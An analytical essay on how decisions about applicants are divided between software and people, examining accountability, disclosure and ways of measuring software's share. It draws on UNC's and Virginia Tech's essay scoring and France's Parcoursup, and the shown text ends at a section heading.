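# Decisions shared between machines and people: accountability and secrecy

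## How a decision can be divided between software and people

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Universities, immigration offices, lenders and employers mostly use it when they receive more applications than their staff can read. The software may apply a simple rule, such as a pass mark, or a statistical model trained on earlier cases to identify which features are associated with success. The delegated share is the part of a selection process, or of its outcomes, that is determined by software rather than by human judgement.

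*Recruitment rewired* (2026), a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concludes that many employers are probably making solely automated decisions. In European and British data protection law, these are decisions in which no person has a real part. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools supported a human decision, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026). The employers had volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding gives no rate for employers in general. At least for hiring, however, the earlier picture of software mainly assisting people now needs correcting. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, expected the complete automation of consequential decisions to stay uncommon, and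 Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, observed that public bodies mostly used algorithms to inform officials.

### Five ways to divide the work

- Software rejects some cases and people read the rest. An employer may turn down applications below a set score before a recruiter can look at them, as the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains to applicants.
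- Software gives a score that people may use. A hiring manager opens a dashboard on which each candidate has a red, amber or green mark, with the candidate's answers alongside.
- Software is one of two readers. At Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, software acts as the second reader of applicants' essays.
- Software orders the queue. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should take up.
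- Software and people each handle part of the pool. In Norway, as Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes, software alone grants some applications for family residence and citizenship, and a caseworker assesses every application that it does not grant.

The European Union plans a split like Norway's for ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa. Software would issue the permit if its checks against police and migration databases found nothing, and a national office would examine the remaining applications. ETIAS is not yet running. Euronews reported an indefinite delay in August (*Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026), and by October Rowland thought a launch before the end of the year was unlikely (*ETIAS*, 2026).

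Many decisions combine several of these arrangements, and a description such as "people may use the score" leaves most of the procedure unspecified. Strandburg compares choosing an arrangement to choices that lawmakers already face. Many American states require courts to find a person intoxicated if their blood-alcohol level is above a fixed limit, and let courts weigh the evidence if it is below. Federal judges must calculate and consider the sentence that official guidelines suggest, but may depart from it. The same number can lead to different outcomes under different schemes, so Strandburg argues that whoever writes the criteria should also specify how to combine the software's output with everything else.

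### Accountability, and what each division does to it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the usual political sense of the word, which is often little more than praise, and it can be checked against the facts. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The consequences may be informal, and a different body may impose them, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is not enough either, because an institution can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it.

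The actor is still a person or an organisation when software does part of the work. Busuioc places responsibility on the officials who decide with a tool's help and on the managers who buy it, and expects developers to build tools that those officials can understand. When a decision is shared, those responsible must explain both how the software reached its output and how that output affected the judgement of the human reviewer, the person who reads the case and can decide otherwise.

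When software rejects applicants without anyone reading their applications, nobody knows the individual case, so the employer can only explain the rule. Whoever chose the threshold and the features that count can answer for those choices. If the formula is simple, this may be a better explanation than many human readers could give, since it is exact and the same for everyone. If the model is too complex for its users to follow, the employer can say little more than that the score was too low. The ICO does not accept the staff who configured the tool as the human part of the decision, because they finished their work long before the applicant applied. Fully automated rejection may be widespread. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, run by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said that they automated rejections entirely.

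When software produces a score that people may use, someone can give reasons for the decision, but it is harder to establish that those reasons produced it. In the ICO's red, amber and green example, a manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Unsuccessful applicants, who are the ones likely to want an explanation, may therefore not get a human decision, while successful applicants do. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) had identified the general problem that human input can be adequate for the pool as a whole but absent for some of the people in it.

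Even a conscientious reviewer may struggle to evaluate a score without knowing what went into it. Strandburg points out that a court can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing how it was set, but a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what went into the recommendation. Busuioc warns that the presence of reviewers who see only the score can become "a hollow check".

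When software is one of two readers and a person is the other, the institution may have a valuable record of a human judgement that the software did not influence, but only if the person reads first or without seeing the software's score. Meeting the duty to explain then depends on how the institution resolves disagreements between the two. If another person decides, that person can give reasons for the result, but if the institution averages the two scores, the human reader can answer for only half of the final number.

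Some sorting tools do little more than match cases to staff. Britain's settlement scheme for European residents used software to send more complex applications to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission regards such tools as low-risk because officials would redirect a case sent to the wrong person. Other tools affect how closely officials examine an applicant. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined those rated riskier more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

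Palmiotto notes that applicants of certain nationalities had waited longer and been refused more often. This does not prove that the tool caused the refusals, because a tool that measured risk correctly would produce the same pattern. But officers tend to find more grounds for refusal when they look harder, and sound reasons for refusing one applicant do not explain why another received less scrutiny. The Home Office's defence would be weaker under Canada's federal rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) applies those rules to triage by machine-defined complexity, as well as to scores and recommendations, even where an officer makes the final decision.

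Ranking cases for people to review can also lead to the lowest-ranked being rejected unread. The ICO's *Key findings* (2026) describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If such a company ranked its applicants and its recruiters read from the top, the recruiters would fill the posts long before they reached the bottom.

If software can approve cases but never refuse them, much of the difficulty for applicants is removed, because a person has reviewed every refusal. However, the reviewer may know that the software declined to approve the case, and may open the file looking for a fault. An institution that wants to find mistaken approvals also has to check a sample of its approvals, because someone who wrongly received a permit will not complain.

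### Three objects of secrecy

An institution can conceal that software is involved in a decision, how much the software contributes, or how its formula works. These are separate secrets, but people often argue about one as if it were another.

The Home Office kept its use of the visa tool secret for about five years. Applicants who do not know that software took part have no reason to ask about it, and may direct their appeal at the wrong thing. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes this as a case where a person appears to make a decision that a machine actually makes, and argues that this deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest it. It also weakens public oversight, because citizens cannot debate whether to automate a task if they believe that officials still perform it. The remedy for this secret is disclosure of use, which means telling people that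 software takes part.

People can know that software is used in a decision without knowing how much of the decision it makes. Candidates in the ICO's study knew about the tools because they had to play the games or answer the recorded questions. But the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed mostly gave general information or pointed to another company's policy, and did not properly inform candidates that software might be making the decision alone. Much of this was probably not concealment, since many of the employers did not think they were automating decisions.

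A score's formula can stay secret even when its use in a decision is public. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A trial judge in Wisconsin openly cited it when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court found no breach of the defendant's rights, although the vendor had not shown its method to the court or the defendant. Busuioc objects that a defendant in that position cannot test whether the score is valid.

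The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to announce beforehand that a system will make the decision "in whole or in part", and to explain afterwards to the people affected how and why it reached the result. The announcement reveals only that a system is used, since "in part" could describe a tool that sorts the post or one that settles nearly everything. For the systems with the greatest impact, the Government of Canada's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also asks departments to publish the criteria and the system's role in the decision.

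A reason for keeping one of these secrets may not apply to the others. The usual argument for hiding a formula is that applicants would game it by changing what the software measures without changing the quality it is meant to measure. But knowing that software closes 60% of the files would not help an applicant raise a score.

### Measuring the share: an example with 10,000 applications

An institution that agrees to publish software's share of its decisions still has to choose what to count. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and has no fixed number of places, so accepting one applicant does not exclude another. Software rejects 6,000 applications before anyone reads them, including 300 that a person would have accepted. People decide the other 4,000 after seeing the software's score, which amounts to a recommendation to accept or reject. They agree with the recommendation in 90% of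 cases, compared with 70% when the institution hides the score.

The formal share is the proportion of cases that software closes without any person looking at them. It is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.

The effective share is the proportion of outcomes that would have been different without the software's output. In the unread pile, that is 300 cases, because a person would also have rejected the other 5,700. In the pile that people read, reviewers agree with the software in 2,800 cases when its score is hidden and in 3,600 when they can see it. Each decision has only two possible outcomes, so the 800 additional agreements are 800 changed outcomes. The total is 1,100 cases, or 11%.

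This is a minimum, because 800 is a net figure. Some reviewers may have moved away from the software's recommendation after seeing it, and each of them cancels out one who moved towards it. At most, reviewers switched to agreement in all 1,200 cases where they would have disagreed with the software had its score been hidden, and switched to disagreement in 400 others. The software would then have changed 1,600 outcomes in the pile that people read and 1,900 altogether, or 19%. The effective share therefore lies between 11% and 19%, and the agreement rates alone cannot narrow it further.

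All of the following are true of this one selection:

| What the institution counts | Cases | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that software closed unread | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% |
| Outcomes that software changed | at least 1,100 of 10,000 | at least 11% |
| Unread rejections that a person would also have made | 5,700 of 6,000 | 95% |
| Overrides, where a reviewer decided against the software | 400 of 4,000 | 10% |
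| Acceptances that software made alone | none | 0% |

A press office can choose facts from this table to suit its audience. It could show a finance committee how much labour the software saves by quoting the 60%. It could reassure anxious applicants that a person makes every acceptance, which is true but leaves out the 6,000 people whose applications no person opened. The choice of denominator also affects how large the loss seems. The 300 lost acceptances are 3% of all applications, but if people accepted 1,000 of the files they read, there were three lost acceptances for every ten made.

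The institution can also leave cases out of the count. Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO does not consider the result a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate anything. If 2,000 of the 6,000 rejections came from such questions, the institution could exclude them and report that software rejected 4,000 of 8,000 applications, or 50%.

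Critics can also misuse the figures. Agreement of 90% does not by itself show deference, which is accepting the software's output without forming a judgement of one's own. These reviewers agreed with the software in 70% of cases even when they could not see its score. High agreement is likely when most applicants fail. Two readers who each reject nine in ten at random, independently of each other, will agree 82% of the time. The rise of 20 percentage points is evidence that the score influenced reviewers, but it does not prove deference. A reviewer who sees an unexpectedly low score, rereads the file and finds a real weakness may change their decision because of the score, but they have still exercised judgement. To distinguish deference from judgement, the institution would need to know whether reviewers opened the files, how long they spent on them, and whether they caught wrong scores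 planted as a test.

Ordinary records would contain the 60% and the 90%, but not the 300 or the 70%, which the effective share also depends on. To obtain those two figures, the institution would have to give people a random sample of the rejected files to read, and hide the score from readers in a random sample of the rest. The answer would still rest on the assumption that people could read all 10,000 applications as carefully as they read the sample, which may be unrealistic if the institution bought the software because it lacked readers.

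## Essay scoring at two American universities, one undisclosed and one announced

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and Virginia Tech, both public universities, use software to score applicants' essays. UNC had used it for more than five years before its student newspaper reported it. Virginia Tech announced its system in July 2025, a week before applications opened. Neither has published enough for an outsider to work out the effective share, though both hold old essays and scores that would help them estimate it.

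### North Carolina's score from one to four

Measurement Incorporated, a testing company in Durham, North Carolina, sells an essay-scoring program called Project Essay Grade. UNC tried it in February 2018 on essays that its admissions staff had already scored, according to *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) in the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel. The university approved a scoring model after a second trial in March 2019 and was still using it in early 2025.

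The program measures features of an essay's text, including word choice, sentence structure and variety, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length. It compares them with the features of essays that people have scored and predicts the score a person would give. It does not judge the essay's ideas. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) reports that the company's chief strategy officer likened this to the way Netflix uses viewing habits to make recommendations. UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators for the program to learn from. Jared Rosenberg, the interim director of undergraduate admissions, told the newspaper that UNC picked this company because its product could assess the mechanics of writing without assessing the content.

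UNC sends the essays to the company without identifying information and gets back a score from one to four, which the evaluator sees on a dashboard with the rest of the application. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, said that evaluators can override a score they disagree with and that the office does not use the scores to cut applicants in a first round. In its 2022-23 guidelines, the office also advised evaluators that reading the essays in full would give them a more accurate sense of a student's writing. UNC did not tell the newspaper how often evaluators override a score.

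The contract's maximum budget was almost $200,000 over all the years to 2025, including $53,000 for the 2024-25 cycle. UNC had received over 73,000 applications the year before, so the maximum for that cycle was about 73 cents an application at the same volume. Feldman said the spending was less than half a percent of the admissions office's budget. She said the main aim was to let evaluators concentrate on what an essay reveals about the applicant, and that the program also scored more consistently than people did. Applications had risen by 57% in five cycles.

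At least two students found out about the undisclosed scoring after using a federal privacy law that lets students see their records. Aidan Hunt, a UNC student who looked at his admissions file in 2020, learned from a member of staff that a computer had scored his essay. Another student mentioned his computer-generated score on Reddit in 2024. Rejected applicants, who had the most reason to ask, do not have the same right, because the law covers only people who have attended the university.

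In January 2025, The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) brought the scoring wider publicity, drawing on the evaluators' guidelines. The university's press office replied that admissions "uses, or plans to use" artificial intelligence for a basic evaluation of grammar and writing, although the system was already more than five years old. The office did not answer when asked how much the score influenced decisions. It named the company only for a later article, and the dates and the budget became public when the newspaper obtained the contract. Measurement Incorporated's website listed school districts and state education departments among its clients, but no universities.

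None of the statements the newspaper printed explains why UNC had not disclosed the software. Beth Lutz, a press officer, said that the university had no legal obligation to require essays or to read them. That may be right, but applicants had good reason to care who was scoring their essays, because UNC rated the essay "very important" in the standard data return that American colleges publish. Lutz also called essays crucial and said that staff read all three that each applicant submits. Anika Singh, a high-school student, learned about the software only after UNC had accepted her. She thought it could be a sensible way to save time, but she wished that the university had been more open about it.

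In an editorial, The Daily Tar Heel (2025) argued that AI should have no significant place in deciding students' futures until it was more reliable. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), an Associated Press report, said that UNC also received many complaints from applicants, parents and students. The university then changed its admissions website, where it now acknowledges using "AI programs to provide data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts. It also says there that trained people evaluate every application and, as ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* reported, that a member of the admissions committee makes the final decision.

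This discloses use and little else. It did reveal something new, since the newspaper's reports had covered essays and not transcripts. But an applicant who reads about "data points" is unlikely to guess that one of them is a mark out of four that depends partly on length and punctuation.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech answer four short questions in up to 120 words each, and the university uses the answers to judge how well applicants fit its mission. Until 2025, two people scored every answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In the system Virginia Tech (2025) announced, software replaces one of the two readers. A second person reads the answer if the software's score and the human reader's differ by more than two points.

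The university had spent three years on the research. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) identified the psychologist Louis Hickman as the team's leader and described the tool as a large language model, the kind of system that underlies chatbots. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, gave more detail in a Forbes interview that the website COWC reposted. Three language models each score the essay, and the majority sets the software's score. The team had also tried other designs, including models that learned to predict past scores, and found that the vote produced the least bias and differed least from human readers. The models run on the university's own computers and receive only the question and the answer, without the applicant's personal details.

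Virginia Tech therefore told applicants more before its first cycle than UNC had told them in five years, but it did not explain how it combines the human and software scores when they are close. Suppose a human reader gives two applicants' essays 8 points each, and the software gives one essay 6 and the other 10. Neither software score differs from the human score by more than two points, so no second person reads either essay. If the human score stands, both applicants get 8. If the university averages the scores, one gets 7 and the other gets 9, a difference due entirely to the software. Over four essays, the difference could reach eight points out of 48. The university has repeatedly said that the software only "confirms" the human score, which suggests that the human score stands, but it has not said so outright.

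The rate at which the second person steps in is also missing. Virginia Tech presented the lower threshold as a gain in accuracy, and it would be a stricter check if the two readers were the same as before, but software has replaced one of them. A program that gave every essay a 7 would be within two points of any human score from 5 to 9. If most human scores fall in that range, such a program would seldom trigger a second human reading, even though it checked nothing. Virginia Tech's models are presumably much better than this, but low disagreement, one of the two measures Espinoza used to explain the choice of design, would not prove it. The rate of agreement between software and people at the top and bottom of the scale would be more informative, especially compared with the rate at which two people used to agree there.

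Espinoza also did not explain what happens if the three models vote for three different scores, which is possible on a 12-point scale, or say whether human readers can see the software's score before they choose their own. Emily Pacheco, who founded a group on AI within the national association of admissions counsellors, praised the university for "keeping the human review independent", which implies that readers cannot see it.

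### The 8,000 hours

Espinoza told Gecker that the software would save "at least 8,000 hours", based on the previous year's 57,622 applications and an average of two minutes an essay. At four essays per applicant, that is 230,488 essays, which would take 7,683 hours to read once. The claim is about 4% too high, apparently because of rounding. In the Forbes interview, Espinoza had said the old system involved nearly 500,000 essays and close to 16,000 hours of work. Those figures count every essay twice because two people read it, and the claimed saving is half of those hours.

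An error of 4% hardly matters when two minutes is a rough average. A more serious problem is that the figure leaves out the extra readings. The saving shrinks by 768 hours for every 10 percentage points by which the share of essays sent to a second person under the new rule exceeds the share sent to a third person under the old one. Virginia Tech has published neither share, but if, hypothetically, 5% of essays used to need an extra reader and 25% now do, the university saves about 6,150 hours. The figure also omits the time the research team spends monitoring the software.

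Most of the hours saved are those of volunteers, the 200 to 300 faculty and staff whom the admissions office recruited and trained each year as second readers. Each is spared 26 to 38 hours on average. The software can process about 250,000 essays in under an hour, and Virginia Tech hoped to send applicants their decisions in late January, instead of late February or early March as in recent years. A person still has to read every essay once, so the change can at most halve the human reading.

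### Whether AI "does not make admissions decisions"

Lutz said that neither AI nor anyone outside the admissions committee decides whom UNC admits, and Virginia Tech wrote of its software that "it does not make decisions". If both universities have described their procedures correctly, the software's formal share of admissions decisions is zero at each, and their applicants are better placed than job applicants whom employers reject for scoring below a threshold.

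The assurance gives no information about the effective share, but there is some evidence that it was above zero at UNC. According to presentations dated 6 January 2023, which The Daily Tar Heel obtained, the admissions office needed to change its provisional decisions on 1,325 applicants to meet its targets. It had to move 175 international applicants into the group it would admit, move 700 North Carolina residents out of that group, and move another 450 residents from the waiting list to rejection. The office told its evaluators to pay attention to the computer-generated essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when they chose whom to move.

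A member of staff had told Hunt that the essay score was not very important to the final decision. Both accounts can be true, because a score can have little weight across 73,000 applications, most of which are clear acceptances or rejections, and still matter for a thousand or so applicants whom the office finds hard to separate. The presentations do not establish how many of the 1,325 would have had a different result without the score, but they make it hard to believe that there were none.

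UNC has also described the division of work in two ways that do not fit together well. Lutz called the score an additional data point that evaluators could use to validate their own scoring, which would make the software a second reader, as at Virginia Tech. Feldman said it freed evaluators from grammar and writing quality so that they could read for other things. In that case, only the software scores the writing, and its score stands unless somebody objects. Measurement Incorporated had offered the program for either role in its original proposal. The difference matters to an applicant with a score of one, because an evaluator who has not assessed the grammar has little basis for overriding the score. Hunt got the impression from the clipped comments in his file ("ppl" for people) that his evaluator had been reading fast.

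Virginia Tech's design supports the assurance better because a person also scores every answer the software scores. WSLS (2025), a local television station, reported the stronger claim that grading and scoring are "by people and people alone". Whether that claim is defensible depends on how the university combines the human and software scores. It has not published its rule, but the claim is false if it averages them.

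If the human score always stands, the claim is close to true, but the software still determines which essays get a second human reading, which every essay used to get. Suppose a tired reader gives 5 points to an essay that most readers would give 7, and the software gives it 7. The gap is exactly two points, so nobody else reads the essay and the applicant keeps the 5. Under the old system, the second reader would probably have raised the result. Espinoza defends the software on the grounds that people get tired and it does not, yet a rule that always keeps the human score would discard the software's better score here. Averaging the two scores would give the applicant 6, but the software would then set part of the mark.

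The consistency that both universities offer as a benefit also applies to the software's mistakes. A careless reader affects only the essays that person reads, about 1,000 for a volunteer at Virginia Tech. If the software undervalues a certain way of writing, it does so for every applicant who writes that way, and a vote among three models corrects the mistake only if the models do not share it.

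How much the software changes admissions depends on how much the essays count. Espinoza said that Virginia Tech's decisions are driven by grades, the difficulty of an applicant's courses and the choice of major, and that essays add something for certain majors. The software might therefore change many essay scores but few admissions decisions. To check, the university could take its several years of essays with two human scores each, replace one of those scores with the software's, rerun the selection and count the applicants whose result changes. This would be harder at UNC, where evaluators have already factored the software's score into their overall judgement. UNC would have to hide the score from some of them. There is now a field experiment on how such advice influences admissions readers.

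### Colleges waiting to see the reaction

Espinoza told Gecker that several universities watching Virginia Tech had contacted him because they were interested in the technology but afraid of a backlash. He summed up their message as "we're watching you, and we'll see how everyone's reacting". This is one official's account of private conversations, and he had an interest in appearing bold, but it fits Gecker's wider finding that some colleges were adding AI to their evaluations quietly. It is also the clearest statement in either case of a motive for secrecy, which was concern about reputation. Espinoza did not report anyone worrying that applicants would exploit the system if they knew about it.

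In the Forbes interview, Espinoza argued instead for disclosure, saying that a university that expects to reveal everything has a reason to be careful and that others can learn from what it publishes. He also said, about a week after the announcement, that he had heard very little apprehension and that most of the people who were worried had not read the university's explanation. Some Virginia Tech students objected, and two told WSLS that a person should read something as personal as these essays.

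Two cases are too few to show whether secrecy hurt UNC or openness protected Virginia Tech. The systems also differ, and the evidence for a calm reception at Virginia Tech comes mostly from the official responsible for its system. Virginia Tech reported in October 2026 that it had received 58,052 applications in the first cycle with the software, another record, and enrolled a class of 7,495. Applications rose by only 430, or 0.7%, after rising 10.2% the year before. The university had also moved its early deadline forward by two weeks, which may have put some people off, so the figures do not show whether the software deterred anyone.

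There is much less information about how well the software performs. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) predicted in January that thousands of students would hear sooner because of AI. Virginia Tech's admissions news in the following months did not include the date its decisions went out, the rate of second human readings or any comparison of the software with the readers it replaced. Espinoza had promised research papers. He has spoken about the system at professional meetings, including an April 2026 session with Pacheco. The abstract for that session, *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026), advertised a case study with lessons from building the tool but contains no results. EDUCAUSE's *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), a conference session that September, again used Virginia Tech as an example of an institution "leading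 the way", so the design was becoming a model for other colleges before outsiders had any figures to judge it by.

Colleges also use software for tasks other than scoring. In autumn 2025, the California Institute of Technology introduced a chatbot for applicants who submit research projects. Applicants upload their research, the chatbot interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, said the aim was to check whether students can "claim this research intellectually". People judge the answers, but because the software chooses the questions, a poor question could prevent an applicant from showing what they know. Caltech could not have kept the chatbot secret, because applicants have to talk to it.

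A tool's influence on admissions is much easier to hide when it writes summaries than when it gives scores. Stony Brook University in New York was testing tools that condense essays and recommendation letters and flag details an admissions officer should consider, such as a death in the family. An officer can override a score that looks wrong, but an officer who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out, and the decision would still count as entirely human.

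A university can review a large number of applications without AI. The University of Michigan received more than 105,000 in 2023-24, well above UNC's total, and an admissions counsellor there confirmed to The Daily Tar Heel that it did not use AI in its review. A former colleague called that a point of pride, though she also remembered the reading as drudgery.

### Guidance from the profession and questions from Congress

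In 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC), the professional body for admissions staff and school counsellors, added a passage on AI to its *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission*. NACAC encourages members to ensure that any use of AI "aligns with our shared values of transparency, integrity, fairness, and respect for student dignity". In a separate item, it asks colleges to publish the factors they consider in admissions decisions.

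UNC could probably have met that second request while its software was still secret, because it had already published that the essay was a very important factor and the item does not cover who or what assesses the essay. The passage on AI mentions transparency but does not specify what a college should tell applicants, or when. An ad hoc NACAC committee on transparency in admissions wanted specific guidelines on how to make the use of AI in reviewing and selecting applicants transparent to applicants. The guide also has no equivalent of the French rule that universities must publish the extent to which they used algorithms in selection.

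Even a precise clause would have little force. Colleges once had to comply with NACAC's code to be members, but in 2017 the United States Department of Justice identified parts of it as anti-competitive, and since 2020 the guide has consisted of recommendations. In Bovens's terms, the association can ask a college to explain itself, but under this guide a college that declines faces no consequence. Student Defense (2026), an advocacy group, published its own voluntary list of dos and don'ts for colleges in May 2026 and warned that unchecked systems could amplify bias and erode applicants' trust.

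Congress could attach consequences, and it has begun to ask questions. On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy for Congress. His letter cites the concern of applicants and parents about whether colleges consider applications fairly when they use AI. It contrasts the public assurances that AI only supplements human review with reports that some colleges use it, or are thinking of using it, to make final decisions. The committee put three questions to the GAO:

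- How do colleges use AI in admissions and in awarding their own scholarships, and how widespread is this?
- How do colleges monitor that use to ensure that the results are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
- How do selected colleges identify and deal with applicants' own use of AI, and how well do they think their efforts work?

Nobody has good figures on how widespread the practice is. The Daily Tar Heel put it at 17% of American universities, citing the trade publication Inside Higher Ed, but the chair of NACAC's admission practices committee told Gecker that the trend was too new to gauge. An answer to the letter's opening question would therefore be valuable. But the letter includes no direct question about whether colleges tell applicants about the software, or how many decisions would have been different without it. A college with UNC's old system could truthfully report that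 it used a program to score grammar, that evaluators could override the score and that a committee made every decision, and the GAO would still not know what happened to the 1,325 applicants in the middle.

Walberg told Mitchell that he hoped the GAO's work would help determine whether Congress should act (*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, 2026). The GAO does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026.

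## University admission in France and the secrecy of the selection committees

Parcoursup is the national website through which people apply for the first year of higher education in France. The higher education ministry launched it in 2018. According to the *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (Roussel, Blaise and colleagues, 2026), it had over a million applicants in 2025 and about 25,800 programmes. The platform's ethics committee, an independent body, writes this report for Parliament each year.

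In France, unlike at UNC, secrecy has an official reason, written into the law: the teachers who select students need to deliberate in private. A students' union challenged that law. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws respect the constitution, upheld it on the condition that every institution publish, after each year's selection, its criteria and the extent to which it used algorithms.

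### From ten choices to an offer

In 2026, applicants had until 12 March to enter up to ten unranked choices and until 1 April to complete their files, according to AFP's *Parcoursup, une réussite technologique mais un échec politique selon un rapport parlementaire* (2026). A committee for each programme then ranked the files. Parcoursup (2026) announced that the rankings would reach the platform on 20 May for checks and that offers would go out on 2 June. When applicants turn down offers, their places go to people further down the lists.

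Selective programmes, such as the preparatory classes for the elite grandes écoles, can reject applicants, but most ordinary university degrees cannot. If a degree has more applicants than places, the university ranks them and puts those it has no room for on a waiting list. Someone far down that list may never get an offer, which has much the same effect as a rejection.

Local software helps each committee rank its applicants. National software then adjusts the committees' rankings for quotas and turns them into offers. Regional education authorities set a minimum share for pupils on scholarships and, in some programmes, a maximum share for applicants from outside the region. The national software therefore changes results without assessing anyone's schoolwork. Roussel and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the quotas got 17,000 scholarship holders into programmes that would probably not have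 made them an offer otherwise.

Under the previous system, Admission post-bac (APB), national software did both jobs for ordinary degrees. It ranked applicants by home region, then by how high they had ranked the degree, then by family situation, and broke any remaining ties by drawing lots. In August 2017 the data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the ministry to correct several breaches of the law. One was that the procedure was fully automated. Another was that applicants who complained got a standard reply with no information about the algorithm, according to the official commentary on the 2020 case, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). The government responded with Parcoursup, whose main change was to have committees of teachers rank the applicants.

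### How a spreadsheet ranks applicants

The ministry offers committees a spreadsheet with one row for each applicant. Some columns contain school marks, and the committee chooses a coefficient for each. Others contain information from an assessment form that the applicant's school fills in. In another column, the committee must enter its own mark after examining the file. Members can also change marks by hand, and the spreadsheet stores a short comment whenever they do. Committees may use other software or none.

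Suppose a law degree has two places and three applicants. The committee gives French a coefficient of 4, history and geography 3, the school's assessment 2 and mathematics 1, and divides the weighted total by 10. All marks are out of 20.

| Applicant | French | History and geography | School's assessment | Mathematics | Score | Score if French counts 3 and history 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
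| Inès | 16 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| Léa | 14 | 14 | 10 | 17 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Karim | 12 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

Inès and Léa get the places before any teacher has opened a file. If the committee had swapped the two largest coefficients, Karim and Léa would have got them. Real committees also choose different coefficients. The Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, reported in *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020) that one law degree in Paris favoured the French mark and another favoured history and geography.

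The compulsory column can change the order. Suppose the committee gives it a coefficient of 1, reads the three files and awards Karim 15 and the others 12. With the original coefficients, Karim's score becomes 13.55 and he overtakes Léa, who has 13.36. But a committee could enter 12 for everybody, which would fill the column without changing the software's order. The temptation to do this grows with the number of files. Reading 3,000 files for five minutes each takes 250 hours, and the auditors found that committees had a few weeks, or sometimes a few days.

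Someone who knows only the coefficients cannot tell how much each subject affects the ranking. If all three applicants had 14 in French, the committee could raise the coefficient for French from 4 to 40 without changing their order. The Cour des comptes explained that a subject affects the ranking only if enough applicants have taken it and their marks differ.

### The exemption of 2018

French law usually gives people broad rights to information about official algorithms. Under a 2016 act, a public body that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must say so in the decision and explain the rules if the person asks. It must also publish the rules of its main algorithms online. A regulation allows the person to find out how much the algorithm contributed to the decision and how, which is close to a right to know the delegated share. The person can also obtain the data, the parameters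 and their weights, and the operations that the software carried out.

The law of 8 March 2018, which established Parcoursup, kept these duties for the national software but lifted them for the committees. The stated purpose was to protect "the secrecy of deliberations". A committee satisfied the general rules if applicants knew they could ask for the criteria and methods used on their own application, and for the teaching-related reasons behind the decision. It did not have to publish its formula, or even tell applicants that software had ranked them. The exemption therefore covered all three objects of secrecy: the use of software, its share in the decision and its formula.

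The government modelled the selection committees' secrecy on that of examination juries, and its official reason was not fear that applicants would game the formula. In 2016 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had ruled that examination juries need not release the records of their deliberations or the documents they prepare for them.

Jacques Grosperrin, who steered the bill through the Senate, pointed out that the national code would be of very limited interest because it did not rank applicants, and that the real question was whether to publish the local algorithms. He proposed an amendment to make their characteristics available. The minister, Frédérique Vidal, persuaded him to withdraw it by saying that the government's text already met his demand. The Senate later voted to delete the exemption, but the National Assembly restored it.

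The ministry published the national algorithm in May 2018. The Cour des comptes found that this was at most 1% of the platform's code (8,679 of some 870,000 lines), and the ministry replied that security flaws and gaps in the documentation prevented it from releasing more. Roussel and colleagues describe the algorithm as totally transparent, which is compatible with the Cour's finding if "the algorithm" means the part that turns rankings into offers. Most of the unpublished code did other things, including supporting the committees.

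### The students' union in court

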